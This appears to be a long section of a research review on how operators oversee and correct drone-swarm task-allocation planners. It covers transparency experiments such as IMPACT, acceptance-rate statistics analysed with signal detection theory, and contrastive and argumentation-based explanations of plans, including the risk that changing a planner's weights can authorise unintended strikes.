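Max-sum passes messages between drones and tasks until each drone can compare the value of the tasks open to it. Drone i normally chooses from a set of tasks, Dᵢ. When the operator fixes it on task j, the software reduces that set to {j}, and the other drones adjust. The planner must keep this assignment even if it lowers the score, so the operator can act on things the score leaves out. For example, max-sum might choose a drone that approaches a task from the east, while the operator would prefer one that approaches from the south and can film important ground on the way.

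The pairs found about as many targets with either method. When drones dropped out, the pairs needed 32 fewer mouse clicks on average with max-sum and completed a mean of 5.9 tasks instead of 2.6. The difference in completed tasks was statistically significant only for tasks at a single point, not for area searches or for all tasks together (p = 0.052). The standard deviation around the mean of 5.9 was 8.1, so a few very productive pairs may account for much of the gain.

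Help from the algorithm did not always make the work feel easier. The planning operators rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, NASA-TLX:

| | Manual allocation | Max-sum with changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| No drones lost | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Three drones lost | 31.0 | 29.9 |

Supervising the algorithm seems to have added work in the undisturbed missions and saved little work when drones were lost. For each method, the missions with drop-outs always came after the undisturbed ones, and performance declined over the session, so fatigue may have contributed to the apparent effect of losing drones.

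Participants assigned drones by hand about five times per mission with the max-sum algorithm and about 25 times without it. Ramchurn and colleagues took this as evidence that people had adopted the algorithm, but the difference does not show whether participants checked the assignments they left unchanged.

Replacing one drone with another also had side effects. Max-sum rearranged the other drones, and users sometimes disagreed with the new arrangement and made further changes by hand. Some learned to work around max-sum's limits, for example by sending two drones to an important area so that one could take over if the other dropped out. One participant wanted to tell the system in advance what to do if a particular drone was lost. Users cannot give such a conditional instruction by fixing a current assignment or changing a weight.

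With a small fleet and a good display, people can also replan without an algorithm. *Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems* (Gupta, Borst and Mulder) cites a 2019 study in which people quickly re-routed vehicles on a screen that showed route patterns, mission constraints and the depot's capacity.

### Giving goals and corrections in ordinary language

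Newer systems let operators type or speak instructions, but it is not always clear from the wording which kind of intervention the operator wants. "Make sure we hit the mortar" could mean raising the mortar's value or sending the strongest drone. In the radar example, raising the mortar's value from 6 to 9 changes nothing, while assigning A to the mortar lowers the chance of destroying the radar from 0.8 to 0.5. The software has to choose an interpretation, so the operator needs to see which one it chose.

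Chen and colleagues tested their language-based planner with 18 volunteers, three of whom had professional expertise. The volunteers planned responses to simulated emergencies by hand and with the system's confirm-and-drag interface.

The system raised average plan quality from 7.9 to 9.0, cut non-specialists' planning time from 101 to 48 seconds, and reduced the average number of interventions from 3.49 to 0.79. The three experts intervened more often than the non-specialists (1.1 times versus 0.3) and produced better plans (9.8 versus 9.0). The extra interventions may have improved the plans, or the experts may simply have known more, so a low number of interventions is a doubtful sign of good supervision. Because the alternative was fully manual planning, the test shows the value of assistance in general but doesn't show whether language works better than checkboxes or hand-fixed assignments.

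The abstract reports a 49 per cent reduction in physiological stress, but that figure comes from the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which measures perceived workload. The paper gives the reduction in stress as 11.2 per cent. Heart rate and skin conductance rose when resources were missing and operators had to direct robots to look for alternatives. A language interface may therefore save operators effort on routine tasks but still leave them to handle the difficult ones.

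In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with a background in drones or robots watched recorded missions and rated the results of a language-based control system and other methods. They generally preferred the language-based system. They did not control the drones, so their ratings cannot show whether an operator would notice a misunderstood instruction or be able to correct it.

Other systems have not been tested in a user study. Sautenkov and colleagues gave their planner one fixed sentence for each type of incident, so their simulations did not test how it handles different people's wording. They plan a user study comparing language commands with manual waypoint planning. That study would also need to include the operator's checking of images after the flight, because missions returned a median of 37 images, many of which did not show the incident.

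In *HECTOR*, an operator can use text, voice or templates to raise a mission's priority or assign particular robots to it. The planner treats a direct assignment as a constraint. In one simulated case with 80 robots, the operator raised the priority of task 30 and ordered ten robots of one type to task 27. This left too few robots of that type for task 30, so the system displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between the two commands, and the operator chose to prioritize task 30.

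This check catches commands that cannot both be carried out, but it would not catch a feasible fix that halves the chance of success elsewhere, as happened when C moved to the mortar. *HECTOR* also lets robots finish tasks they have started, even when priorities change, which avoids half-finished deliveries. An armed swarm would need a different rule, because a commander who drops a target from the priorities may expect a drone already on its way to turn back.

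Another approach is to alter the planner so that it produces the plan a supervisor wants. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization* (2024) describes algorithms that do this for a greedy planner when a supervisor suggests a path. They have so far run only in numerical simulations. In the radar example, the operator would learn that the truck's value must exceed 12 before the planner sends B there. The need for such a large change would be a sign that the operator's wish has little to do with the truck's value.

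### When a changed goal permits an attack

Assigning a drone to a target by hand is precise, and a log of the assignment shows what the operator decided. The work grows, however, with the number of drones to redirect. Changing the planner's goal takes one action for a swarm of any size, which suits an order such as "cover more ground", but the operator cannot easily foresee which assignments will change, if any. None of these experiments had the same people use both methods with the same planner and compared their errors, so the choice between the methods is based partly on reasoning rather than a direct comparison.

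Software can make both kinds of change more predictable by recomputing the plan before the change takes effect. It could then list every drone that would switch targets and every target that would gain or lose a drone. The operator would see, for example, that fixing drone B on the truck sends drone C to the mortar, or that setting the truck's value to 10 doesn't change the plan.

The list matters most when it contains a target that nobody intended to attack. Suppose a planner can hold drones in reserve and subtracts 4 points for each drone it uses. Its recognition software has labelled a distant object as a truck, worth 3 points, and the reserve drone has a 0.8 chance of destroying it. The expected gain is 2.4 points, which is less than 4, so the drone stays in reserve. The commander then doubles the value of all trucks to stop a convoy somewhere else. The expected gain rises to 4.8, and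 the planner assigns the drone to an object that no person has looked at.

If the system treats the new weight as permission to fire, the commander has unknowingly authorised that attack. Manually assigning a drone to a target can have the same effect, because the drone it displaces may go to a target that the earlier plan left alone.

In the experiment by Clare and colleagues, selecting destruction allowed the planner only to schedule strikes. A person still had to label each target as hostile and approve each launch. An armed swarm with automatic target recognition and no launch approval would lack both steps. If its operator selected destruction at minute 15, that click would also authorize a strike on a vehicle the drones first detected at minute 17.

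## Experiments on how often operators accept plans unchanged

The unmodified acceptance rate is the share of proposed plans that operators approve without changes, which a ground station can log. A rate of 94 per cent, for example, does not by itself prove that operators approve plans without checking them, as a critic may claim, or that the plans are good, as a manufacturer may claim. An operator who approves a plan unread will miss a change such as new weights sending a reserve drone towards an object that nobody has looked at.

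### What the acceptance rate leaves out

Two operators can accept the same share of plans even if only one of them reads the plans. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 plans are good and 50 are bad. An operator who reads each plan and accepts 98 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones accepts 941 in total. An operator who reads nothing and rejects 59 plans at random also accepts 941.

| | Careful operator | Random operator |
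|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 931 | 894 |
| Bad plans accepted | 10 | 47 |
| Good plans rejected | 19 | 56 |
| Bad plans rejected | 40 | 3 |
| Unmodified acceptance rate | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The general formula is

A = g · a + (1 − g) · b

Here A is the unmodified acceptance rate, g is the share of plans that are good, a is the share of good plans the operator accepts unchanged, and b is the share of bad plans the operator accepts unchanged. For the careful operator, A = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.941. Many other values of a and b give the same total, so the 59 plans rejected out of 1,000 could include all 50 bad ones or none of them.

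If the acceptance rate is higher than the share of good plans, the operator must have accepted some bad ones. For example, if 95 per cent of 1,000 plans are good and an operator accepts 98 per cent, the operator must have accepted at least 30 of the 50 bad plans. In general, the share of bad plans accepted, b, is at least (A − g) / (1 − g), where A is the acceptance rate and g is the share of good plans. Calculating this minimum requires knowing g, which an approval log does not record.

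Rates from swarms of different sizes are also hard to compare, because larger plans contain more assignments to change. If an operator has a 2 per cent chance of changing each assignment, independently of the others, a plan for three drones stays unchanged 94 per cent of the time and a plan for twenty drones only 67 per cent, even though the operator is no more attentive with the larger swarm.

### Scoring good and bad plans separately

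Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted an operator's decisions by whether the software was right. In the terms used for allocation plans, their scheme has five outcomes:

| Plan | Operator's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Accepts it | Correct acceptance |
| Good | Overrides it | Wrong rejection |
| Bad | Overrides it and corrects the fault | Correct rejection |
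| Bad | Accepts it | Wrong acceptance |
| Bad | Changes it without correcting the fault | Error |

The last row matters wherever operators can edit plans. In the earlier example with the outdated battery reading, sending drone A to the radar was a mistake because it had only a 0.3 chance against it. An operator who swapped the targets of B and C would have lowered the acceptance rate, but A would still be heading for the radar, and the score would fall from 7.8 to 6.9. A measure that counts every logged edit as oversight would include this swap.

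Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people separate signals from noise, turns the rates of correct and wrong acceptance into two measures. Sensitivity is how well the operator tells good plans from bad ones, and response bias is how readily the operator accepts plans of either kind. The usual formulas are

d′ = z(a) − z(b)  and  c = −½ · [z(a) + z(b)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.98 becomes about 2.05. The careful operator has a sensitivity d′ of 2.9, and the random operator has a sensitivity of 0. Both lean towards acceptance, since their values of c are negative (−0.6 and −1.6). A supervisor who wanted fewer bad plans to go through could ask the careful operator to be stricter, but asking the random operator to do so would only produce more random rejections.

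The time an operator spends on a plan is weaker evidence. Someone who approves a plan half a second after it appears cannot have read twenty assignments, but someone who takes thirty seconds could have been studying it carefully or been distracted. Comparing the same operator's times on different plans is more useful. Operators who regularly take longer over bad plans than good ones have probably noticed something, even if they then accept the bad plans.

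Chen and Procci's group also distinguished reliance from compliance. In their sense, operators rely more on the software when they consult fewer other sources, and they comply if they then follow its advice. An operator who reads the intelligence reports, looks at the camera image and then accepts the plan has low reliance and high compliance. One who accepts it without looking at anything else has high reliance and high compliance, but the two operators' approval logs would look the same.

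### Three levels of information about a plan

Chen and Procci's group proposed these measures as part of a model of what software should show its operator, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. It borrows from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. The model has a matching level of information for each. Applied to the radar example, the levels might look like this:

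| Level | What the software shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, current state and proposed actions | A to the radar, B to the mortar, C to the truck |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | The radar has the highest value, and A has the best chance against it |
| 3 | Expected results, chances of success and uncertainty | B has a 0.4 chance of destroying the mortar, and A's battery reading is ten minutes old |

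The levels do not have to build on one another. The model's designers suggested that an operator with little time might need only the proposed action and its expected result. They aimed for calibrated trust, which means that people accept good advice and reject bad advice. An operator should therefore trust the planner less if the display shows that it is unreliable.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) explains how the second level, which shows the planner's reasons, could help. A planner may be working around a constraint that no longer matters, and an operator with a newer intelligence report could tell it to ignore that constraint. Without the reasons on the screen, the operator might never learn that the constraint was affecting the plan.

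### The IMPACT experiments

The US Department of Defense funded IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), a project on software that helps one person direct several unmanned vehicles. Two experiments used a simplified version of its planner to test the transparency model. The participants were college students, who each directed six vehicles (two in the air, two on the ground and two on the water) to defend a simulated base.

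Before each mission the participant watched the vehicles' positions and received four messages, two of which were relevant to the task. The planner then proposed plan A, the vehicle and route it ranked highest, and plan B as a backup. The participant had to choose between them by weighing factors such as speed, sensor coverage and the vehicles' capabilities.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) gave each participant 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. In three of every eight, plan A was the wrong choice because the planner lacked outside information, such as a change in the commander's intent.

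The first display showed only the basic plan. The second added the planner's reasons in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart, whose wedges showed how much each factor counted. The third added projections and their uncertainty, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons, and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection for the two fuller displays and their gains over the basic one. Subtracting the gains gives the basic display's rates. The last two columns combine the rates, weighted by the number of missions of each kind.

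| Display | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Chose plan A, all missions | Chose the right plan, all missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| With reasons, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

The acceptance rate hardly changed, although participants became much better at choosing. Their sensitivity, calculated roughly from the group averages, rose from 0.8 to 1.6 and then to 2.1. The acceptance rate was highest with the middle display and lowest with the fullest one. An evaluator who recorded only how often people chose plan A would have concluded that the displays made almost no difference.

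With the basic display, participants did little better than if they had always chosen plan A, which was right in 62.5 per cent of missions. They accepted almost half of the wrong plans. Adding reasons to the display improved the rates of both correct acceptance and correct rejection. The third display significantly improved correct rejection, but did not significantly improve correct acceptance any further.

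Bhaskara credits the uncertainty information with encouraging participants to question and reject bad plans. That is plausible, but the third display also added projections, so the experiment cannot show which addition was responsible.

Participants took about the same time to decide with each display, and their workload did not differ significantly. With the fullest display, they rejected more of the planner's wrong suggestions than with the basic one, yet rated its ability to suggest decisions higher.

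A follow-up experiment tried to separate uncertainty from projections. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army report by Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), describes its three displays. The first showed the plan with reasons, the second added projections, and the third also added uncertainty. The researchers had also moved most of the extra information to a separate area below the map, with text and sliding bars for factors such as time and fuel. In one uncertainty message, operators read that the length of a search was unknown and that the plan was based on a quick find.

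Participants again performed best with the fullest display, and Barnes and colleagues report that the improvement was clearest in correct rejections. But this time participants took significantly longer to decide with fuller displays. The 2018 article on the transparency model suggests that they spent the extra time reading. The new layout may also have slowed them, because they had to look back and forth between the map and the area below it.

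Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, also found that performance and trust calibration were better with fuller displays. Response times were longer, but perceived workload did not increase significantly. The paper describes a different set of displays, however. The first showed only a map with vehicle locations and proposed routes, the second added reasons, and the third added uncertainty. Neither description allows a firm estimate of the separate effect of showing uncertainty. Bhaskara noted that an early report of the follow-up omitted the statistics needed to judge the differences in correct acceptance.

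Participants in the follow-up made their best decisions with the display that showed uncertainty, but they rated it the least usable. A military customer who chose a display based on operators' preferences might therefore buy one that leads to worse decisions.

These experiments are good evidence that people can use a planner's reasons to recognise when outside information has made its plan wrong. However, they tested a favourable case, because participants received the decisive information in a message and everything the display showed was accurate. With the outdated battery reading, the display would instead show a convincing reason for sending A to the radar and a precise but false chance of success. Plan B was also right whenever plan A was wrong, so participants never had to repair a plan or reject both.

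Each participant saw only three wrong plans per display, so one person's rate of correct rejection could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. That is enough to compare group averages but far too coarse to certify an individual operator.

### A reason that helped and a detail that hurt

In another series of Army experiments, more information did not always help. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages from their command. Software called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong.

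One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and how old the report was, for example one hour. In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative.

The group that saw only the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than either of the other groups. Adding the age of the report largely removed this benefit. Incorrect rejections did not differ between the groups, so the reason had not simply made people more likely to reject suggestions. The two groups that accepted more wrong suggestions also reported more trust in the software, which is further evidence against using trust ratings to measure oversight.

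Participants could see how old a report was, but they had to work out for themselves whether fog reported an hour earlier was still there. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged participants to go along with the software. Knowing a report's age should still be useful, as when a battery reading is old, but a display might do better to show the effect of old data, for example by widening the range given for the drone's chance of success. The convoy experiments did not test this.

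In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. They rejected more suggestions than in the first experiment, regardless of what the software explained, and its reasons had little effect on complacency (failing to check a system because it usually works). Differences between participants mattered more, and those whose questionnaire answers suggested a low tendency towards complacency did better than the others when the software gave reasons. A comparable display for a swarm would show an alternative plan alongside the proposed one, and on this evidence that might matter more than a fuller explanation of the proposal. However, the experiment tested a choice between two routes, and comparing two plans for twenty drones is much harder.

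Results on other tasks are mixed. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes an experiment by Helldin in which participants classified targets with no support, with a proposed answer, or with an answer and its reasons. More transparency improved their performance but also increased their workload and slowed them down. The participants thought that more training would have made them faster and better. Chan also reviews work by Rovira and others in which background information improved performance when the task was demanding but made no difference when it was easy. Operators may therefore need explanations most when they have the least time to read them.

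### Editing rates in other allocation experiments

In the OPS-USERS experiments, the nine participants who consistently followed the prompts accepted roughly 70 per cent of the proposed plans unchanged. Cummings and colleagues did not plant bad plans or mark each proposal as good or bad, so the results don't show how many of these participants' changes corrected a fault, or how many of the plans they accepted unchanged should have been approved.

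Operators who edit plans more do not always supervise better. The experts in the chemical-plant study intervened more and produced better plans, but the one-goal operators that Clare and colleagues tested made more changes without an overall gain, perhaps to make up for the limits of their interface. An editing rate is hard to interpret without an independent score for the plan before and after the edit.

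### When bad plans are rare

The planner in the first IMPACT experiment was wrong in 37.5 per cent of missions. An army is unlikely to field a planner that fails this often, and an operator who sees so many errors has good reason to check every plan.

Suppose that a planner is wrong once in 100 plans and that operators reject good and bad plans at the same rates as they did with the fullest IMPACT display. Over 1,000 plans they would correctly reject about eight of the ten bad ones, but also about 109 of the 990 good ones. Only 7 per cent of their rejections would be right, compared with 82 per cent at the error rate in the experiment, even though their ability to tell good plans from bad would be the same. Checking would then be worthwhile only if letting a bad plan through did more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The ratio is surely far higher for a strike on an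 ambulance, but probably not for a slightly wasteful search route.

Commanders would soon criticise operators who rejected so many good plans, and the operators would probably become more lenient. If they rejected only 2 per cent of good plans but could still tell good plans from bad equally well (a sensitivity of 2.1), the same statistical model predicts that they would catch 52 per cent of bad plans instead of 81 per cent.

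Operators may also become less able to catch faulty plans. The 2018 article on the transparency model lists high reliability, inexperience and high workload among the conditions that encourage automation bias. An operator who has approved 300 sound plans in a row has learned that checking finds nothing. The IMPACT participants could not have learned this, because they encountered three faults in every eight missions.

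Oversight is also difficult to measure when bad plans are rare. If one plan in 100 is bad, most people in an experiment with 24 missions would never see a bad one. To estimate a correct-rejection rate of about 80 per cent to within 10 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, an evaluator needs around 60 bad plans. At that rate, collecting them would take about 6,000 plans, and someone would have to identify the bad ones afterwards.

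Researchers plant faults in plans to test whether operators catch them, and armies could do the same in exercises. The faults have to resemble those the planner makes in practice, including wrong inputs as well as obvious errors such as assigning one drone two tasks at the same time. It also helps to record which faults the operator could have detected from the available information. If the operator had no way to know that a battery reading was old, wrongly accepting the plan is evidence of a problem with the display or the sensors, and only weak evidence about the operator's diligence. During real missions, the software would have to block a plan with a planted fault even if the operator approved it, and the interruption could be dangerous.

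Planting faults creates another problem, because operators who know that one plan in ten is faulty will check plans more carefully than they would in combat. An evaluator could vary the frequency of faults between sessions and measure how much less often operators reject faulty plans as faults become rarer, but neither IMPACT experiment did this.

The other differences from combat are harder to quantify. The IMPACT participants were students, and no one died when they chose wrongly. Real danger might make trained officers more careful, or it might make them approve plans faster because a delay could get people on their own side killed. Officers may also have to explain to a superior why they rejected a plan, but not why they approved one. Bhaskara wrote in 2017 that researchers still had to find out whether time pressure or additional workload would reduce the benefits of transparency. The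 IMPACT percentages are therefore better evidence of which display helps more than of how many bad plans a crew would stop.

### When high acceptance is reasonable

Defenders of fast planners reply that operators should accept nearly every plan if the planner is nearly always right. In the first example, an operator who accepted every plan would be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 97.1 per cent for the careful operator and 89.7 per cent for the random one. Rejecting plans merely to appear independent is worse than rejecting none. Requiring operators to reject a minimum share of plans is also worse, unless they can tell which ones are bad.

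A planner's good record can explain a high acceptance rate, but it is not evidence that the operator would prevent a bad strike. An operator who accepts every plan adds little, because the same strikes would have gone ahead without them. High acceptance is justified when the operator has checked what they can and would have refused a plan with a visible fault.

An army could test whether operators check plans carefully by lowering the quality of the plans during an exercise without telling them. If the share of bad plans rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the careful operator's acceptance rate falls from 94.1 to 82.4 per cent, while the random operator's rate stays the same. An unchanged rate would not prove carelessness, because an operator may study every plan and still be unable to see the faults. A record of what the operator opened before approving each plan, such as the camera image or the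 latest message, would help to distinguish such operators from careless ones.

Paired trials would be a more direct test. Two similar crews receive the same plan, but one also receives a message showing that the plan is wrong, such as a report that friendly troops have moved next to the mortar. If crews approve the plan equally often with and without the message, the message had no effect on their decisions, however long they looked at the screen.

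## Methods for explaining allocations, and tests with users

An operator may doubt only one part of a plan. They may want to know why drone A is going to the radar, why it isn't going to the mortar, why drone C is idle, or what would make the planner choose differently.

Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, collected such questions through an online questionnaire completed by 26 people with at least a year's experience of swarm robotics. The respondents imagined drones searching for hurricane survivors and wrote down what they would ask if the swarm suddenly stopped or missed casualties. Of 57 mentions, 18 were about consensus, such as how many drones agreed on what they had seen, and 14 were about routes. Only eight were about scheduling, such as why a particular group of drones had a particular task. Neither failure involved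 a strange allocation, so the count probably understates how often operators would ask about one. The respondents were mostly researchers rather than people who command swarms, and the study did not test whether answering the questions would help.

### Forcing in the operator's alternative

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" by working out the consequences of choosing "that". *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method in which the software turns the operator's alternative into a constraint, solves the problem again, and reports the difference between the two plans.

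In the radar example, the planner sends A to the radar, B to the mortar and C to the truck, for a score of 12.8. Suppose the operator asks why A isn't going to the mortar. If A must go to the mortar, the best plan sends B to the radar, leaves C on the truck and scores 11.6. The short answer is that the change would lose 1.2 points. The full answer is that the mortar's contribution would rise by 1.8, from 2.4 to 4.2, while the radar's would fall by 3.0, from 8.0 to 5.0.

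The new plan may differ from the old one in many places, which makes the full answer long. Zehtabi and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changes. In the notation used earlier for replanning, the solver maximises α · S(x) − β · d(x, x₀), where S is the score and d counts the changes from the original plan. A large α puts the score first, and a large β puts a short explanation first. The choice can alter the answer considerably, as it does if the operator asks why C isn't going to the radar:

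| | Radar | Mortar | Truck | Score | Drones that change target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed plan | A | B | C | 12.8 | – |
| C forced to the radar, score first | C | A | B | 10.9 | 3 |
| C forced to the radar, fewest changes first | C | B | A | 9.1 | 2 |

The operator's idea would lose 1.9 points if the planner could rearrange the other drones freely, but an operator who saw only the shorter explanation would think it would lose 3.7. Zehtabi and colleagues compared the two settings on 100 small task-allocation problems and found identical results in only 30.

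A contrastive explanation also repeats any error in the planner's data. If the planner used the outdated battery reading described earlier, the software would report that moving A from the radar to the mortar loses 1.2 points, when the move would gain 3.8.

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tries to make such errors visible by including some of the data in its explanations. The operator proposes a different allocation, and the software works out the resulting schedule and routes. It checks that the robots have the right equipment, that the tasks are in a permitted order and that there is a usable route. It then lists the main differences in time, along with the capabilities and speeds behind them. One sample explanation compares an ambulance travelling at 40 metres per second with a dump truck travelling at 4. The ambulance's true speed in the exercise was 8 metres per second.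 An operator could spot the error by recognising that 40 metres per second, or 144 kilometres an hour, is too fast for an ambulance crossing rubble.

### Negotiation trees and argumentation

*'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a method for dividing tasks among people, who know how burdensome each task is for themselves but can only guess how burdensome it is for their teammates. A central allocator simulates a negotiation in which it makes an offer and each person accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the next person offers whichever remaining allocation would be least burdensome for them. The allocator reasons backwards from the last possible offer to find an allocation that everyone would accept.

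If someone objects and proposes a counter-allocation, the allocator starts a new negotiation from that proposal, using everyone's true costs. The resulting negotiation tree is the explanation, showing who would refuse, what they would offer instead, and that the objector would end up no better off than under the original plan.

The method would suit two platoons that share a swarm. Suppose the plan uses 50 minutes of flight time from the first platoon's drones. That platoon's commander proposes handing one task to the second platoon, believing it would take 10 minutes of the second platoon's flight time. The tree would show that it would actually take 40 minutes, that the second platoon would refuse, and that further bargaining would still leave the first platoon using at least 50 minutes. The method is less useful to a single operator with one swarm, because drones have no interests to defend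 and a plan that is fair to each of them may be poor for the mission.

Argumentation represents a plan as a set of claims that can conflict. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) uses nurses and shifts as its example, but the method applies equally well to drones. Suppose drone 1 is assigned inspections lasting 10 and 20 minutes, and drone 2 is assigned one lasting 10 minutes. Each possible pairing of a drone with one of these three inspections is a claim, and two claims "attack" each other if they give the same inspection to different drones. A plan is feasible if its claims don't attack one another and do attack every claim left out, which means that every inspection has exactly one drone.

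The software then looks for improvements. Drone 1 would finish after 30 minutes and drone 2 after 10, but moving drone 1's shorter task to drone 2 would let both finish after 20. The software changes the attacks so that the current plan fails the test, and fills in a template sentence with the task to move. It handles orders in the same way, by making a forbidden pairing attack itself and letting nothing attack a required one.

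This method can answer a question about an idle drone by identifying a task it should take over. But it checks only single moves and swaps between two drones, so a plan can pass even when rearranging tasks among three drones would improve it. It also assumes that every drone would take the same time to do a given task, and the only goal is to finish early.

### Impossible orders, sensitivity ranges and learned behaviour

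Sometimes the planner finds no plan. According to Zehtabi and colleagues, most research on explaining optimisation models has dealt with this case, often by finding a minimal set of constraints to relax. Suppose the operator orders the planner to keep drone A in reserve, to give the radar at least a 0.7 chance of destruction and to send at most one drone to each target. The best remaining drone, B, has only a 0.5 chance. Dropping any one of the three orders solves the problem. Without the first, the planner can send A, which has a 0.8 chance. Without the second, it can send B alone, and without the third, it can send B and C together, which reach exactly 0.7. An explanation that lists only these three of the operator's twenty-three orders shows the operator which ones to consider dropping. The software can find such a list by removing one order at a time and checking whether the rest are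 still impossible to satisfy together.

A sensitivity range shows how far a number can move before the best plan changes. In the radar example, with everything else fixed, the proposed plan stays best under these conditions:

- The radar is worth more than 6 (the planner uses 10).
- The mortar is worth between 1.5 and 10 (the planner uses 6).
- The truck is worth less than 12 (the planner uses 3).
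- A's chance against the radar is above 0.68 (the planner uses 0.8).

The last range comes from the contrastive calculation. The best plan that does not send A to the radar scores 1.2 less, so A's contribution there can fall by 1.2, from 8.0 to 6.8, before that plan is equally good. If the display also shows that A's battery reading is ten minutes old, the operator knows which reading to check again. But each range is valid only while the other numbers stay the same. For example, if the radar is worth 8 and the mortar 9, each value is within its range, but the best plan sends A to the mortar.

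Learned allocators have no list of bids or constraints to show. Researchers can instead summarise what the robots usually do, or answer particular questions about their behaviour. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) does both for simulated search-and-rescue robots. To produce a summary, software can run the trained network through many simulated missions, group similar situations, and draw a graph of which tasks tend to follow which. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) covers robots that each decide for themselves, and compares a new kind of summary with one that places a separate graph for each robot side by side. With separate graphs, a supervisor of twenty drones would have to work out how twenty graphs fit together. A summary of usual behaviour may also omit the rare situation the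 operator is asking about.

### When no drone holds the full reasoning

Most of these methods need the planner's data in one place. In the table, n is the number of drones or team members and m is the number of tasks.

| Method | Extra computation | If the drones allocate among themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | One more solution per question | The ground station needs every drone's scores |
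| Negotiation tree | Up to nᵐ offers, or about 10²⁶ for twenty drones and twenty tasks | It needs every member's true costs |
| Argumentation | Grows at most with n²m² | It needs the complete plan and the task times, but not the bids |
| Reasons for infeasibility | About one check per constraint | It needs every constraint, including those stored on board |
| Sensitivity range | One or more solutions per number | It needs every drone's scores |
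| Summary of learned behaviour | Many simulated missions beforehand | Available, but does not explain the present decision |

In tests by Zehtabi and colleagues, explaining a task allocation took longer than computing it, but usually no more than ten times as long. The negotiation trees were much smaller than the worst case. With two people and five projects, the longest had eight steps out of a possible 31.

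Even with all the data, a ground station can give a correct answer that doesn't explain the drones' choice. The bundle algorithm described earlier sends B to the truck and C to the mortar, for a total of 11.9. If the operator asks why B isn't going to the mortar, a central solver will find that sending it there would be better by 0.9. But the drones never made this comparison, and B got the truck because it outbid C. The operator needs the bids to understand how the plan arose and the central solution to judge whether it is good. The station could also rerun the bidding with B barred from the truck to show what the drones would do under that instruction.

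### What the user tests measured

Researchers have tested several of these methods with people, but most of the tests measured whether participants liked or understood the explanation. Zehtabi and colleagues gave 207 computer science students solutions that were deliberately unfavourable to them. Some students then read "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated", and others learned how much the group would lose if they got what they wanted. In the task-allocation problem, satisfaction on a five-point scale averaged 1.63 after the apology and 2.70 after the explanation of the group's loss. The wish to complain averaged 4.00 after the apology and 2.67 after the explanation.

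This experiment measured how satisfied participants were. The solutions were the best for the group, so participants may have been right to complain less. But the wish to complain also leads operators to reject a plan, and the experiment included no faulty solutions, so it could not show whether participants would still object when they should. In a further test with 40 people, contrastive explanations reduced the wish to complain more than counterfactual ones, which describe the inputs that would have given the person what they wanted. The difference was significant in only one of two kinds of problem.

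Zahedi and colleagues also measured opinions, in studies with 38 and 40 students. Most participants thought the proposed allocations were fair. In the larger of the two problems given to the group of 38, those who objected rated three explanations out of five:

| Explanation | Understandable | Convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement that the others would refuse | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| List of all the costs | 4.2 | 3.4 |
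| Negotiation tree | 3.8 | 4.4 |

People rated the same explanation as the most convincing and the hardest to understand. Fewer than half of the 38 participants rated the explanations, so the exact scores are unreliable, but the pattern is a reason not to use persuasiveness as a measure of oversight.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, measured how advice from software affected performance when one operator supervised six simulated search drones. The software monitored the operator, predicted the long-term effect of possible actions, and recommended up to three, such as changing a drone's altitude or checking a possible detection. It did not explain allocations. Forty people took part in two groups. The first group's missions supplied examples for training the software, and the second group flew with and without its advice.

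With the advice, operators found 20 per cent more targets and searched 26 per cent more of the area, and their workload did not change significantly. The evidence for the increase in targets is weaker than the p-value of 0.04 suggests, because that value comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.08 in a two-sided one. Participants liked the software and followed its advice in most cases. Barr and colleagues do not report deliberately including any bad advice, so the experiment shows that following mostly useful advice helped, but not whether operators would have rejected harmful advice.

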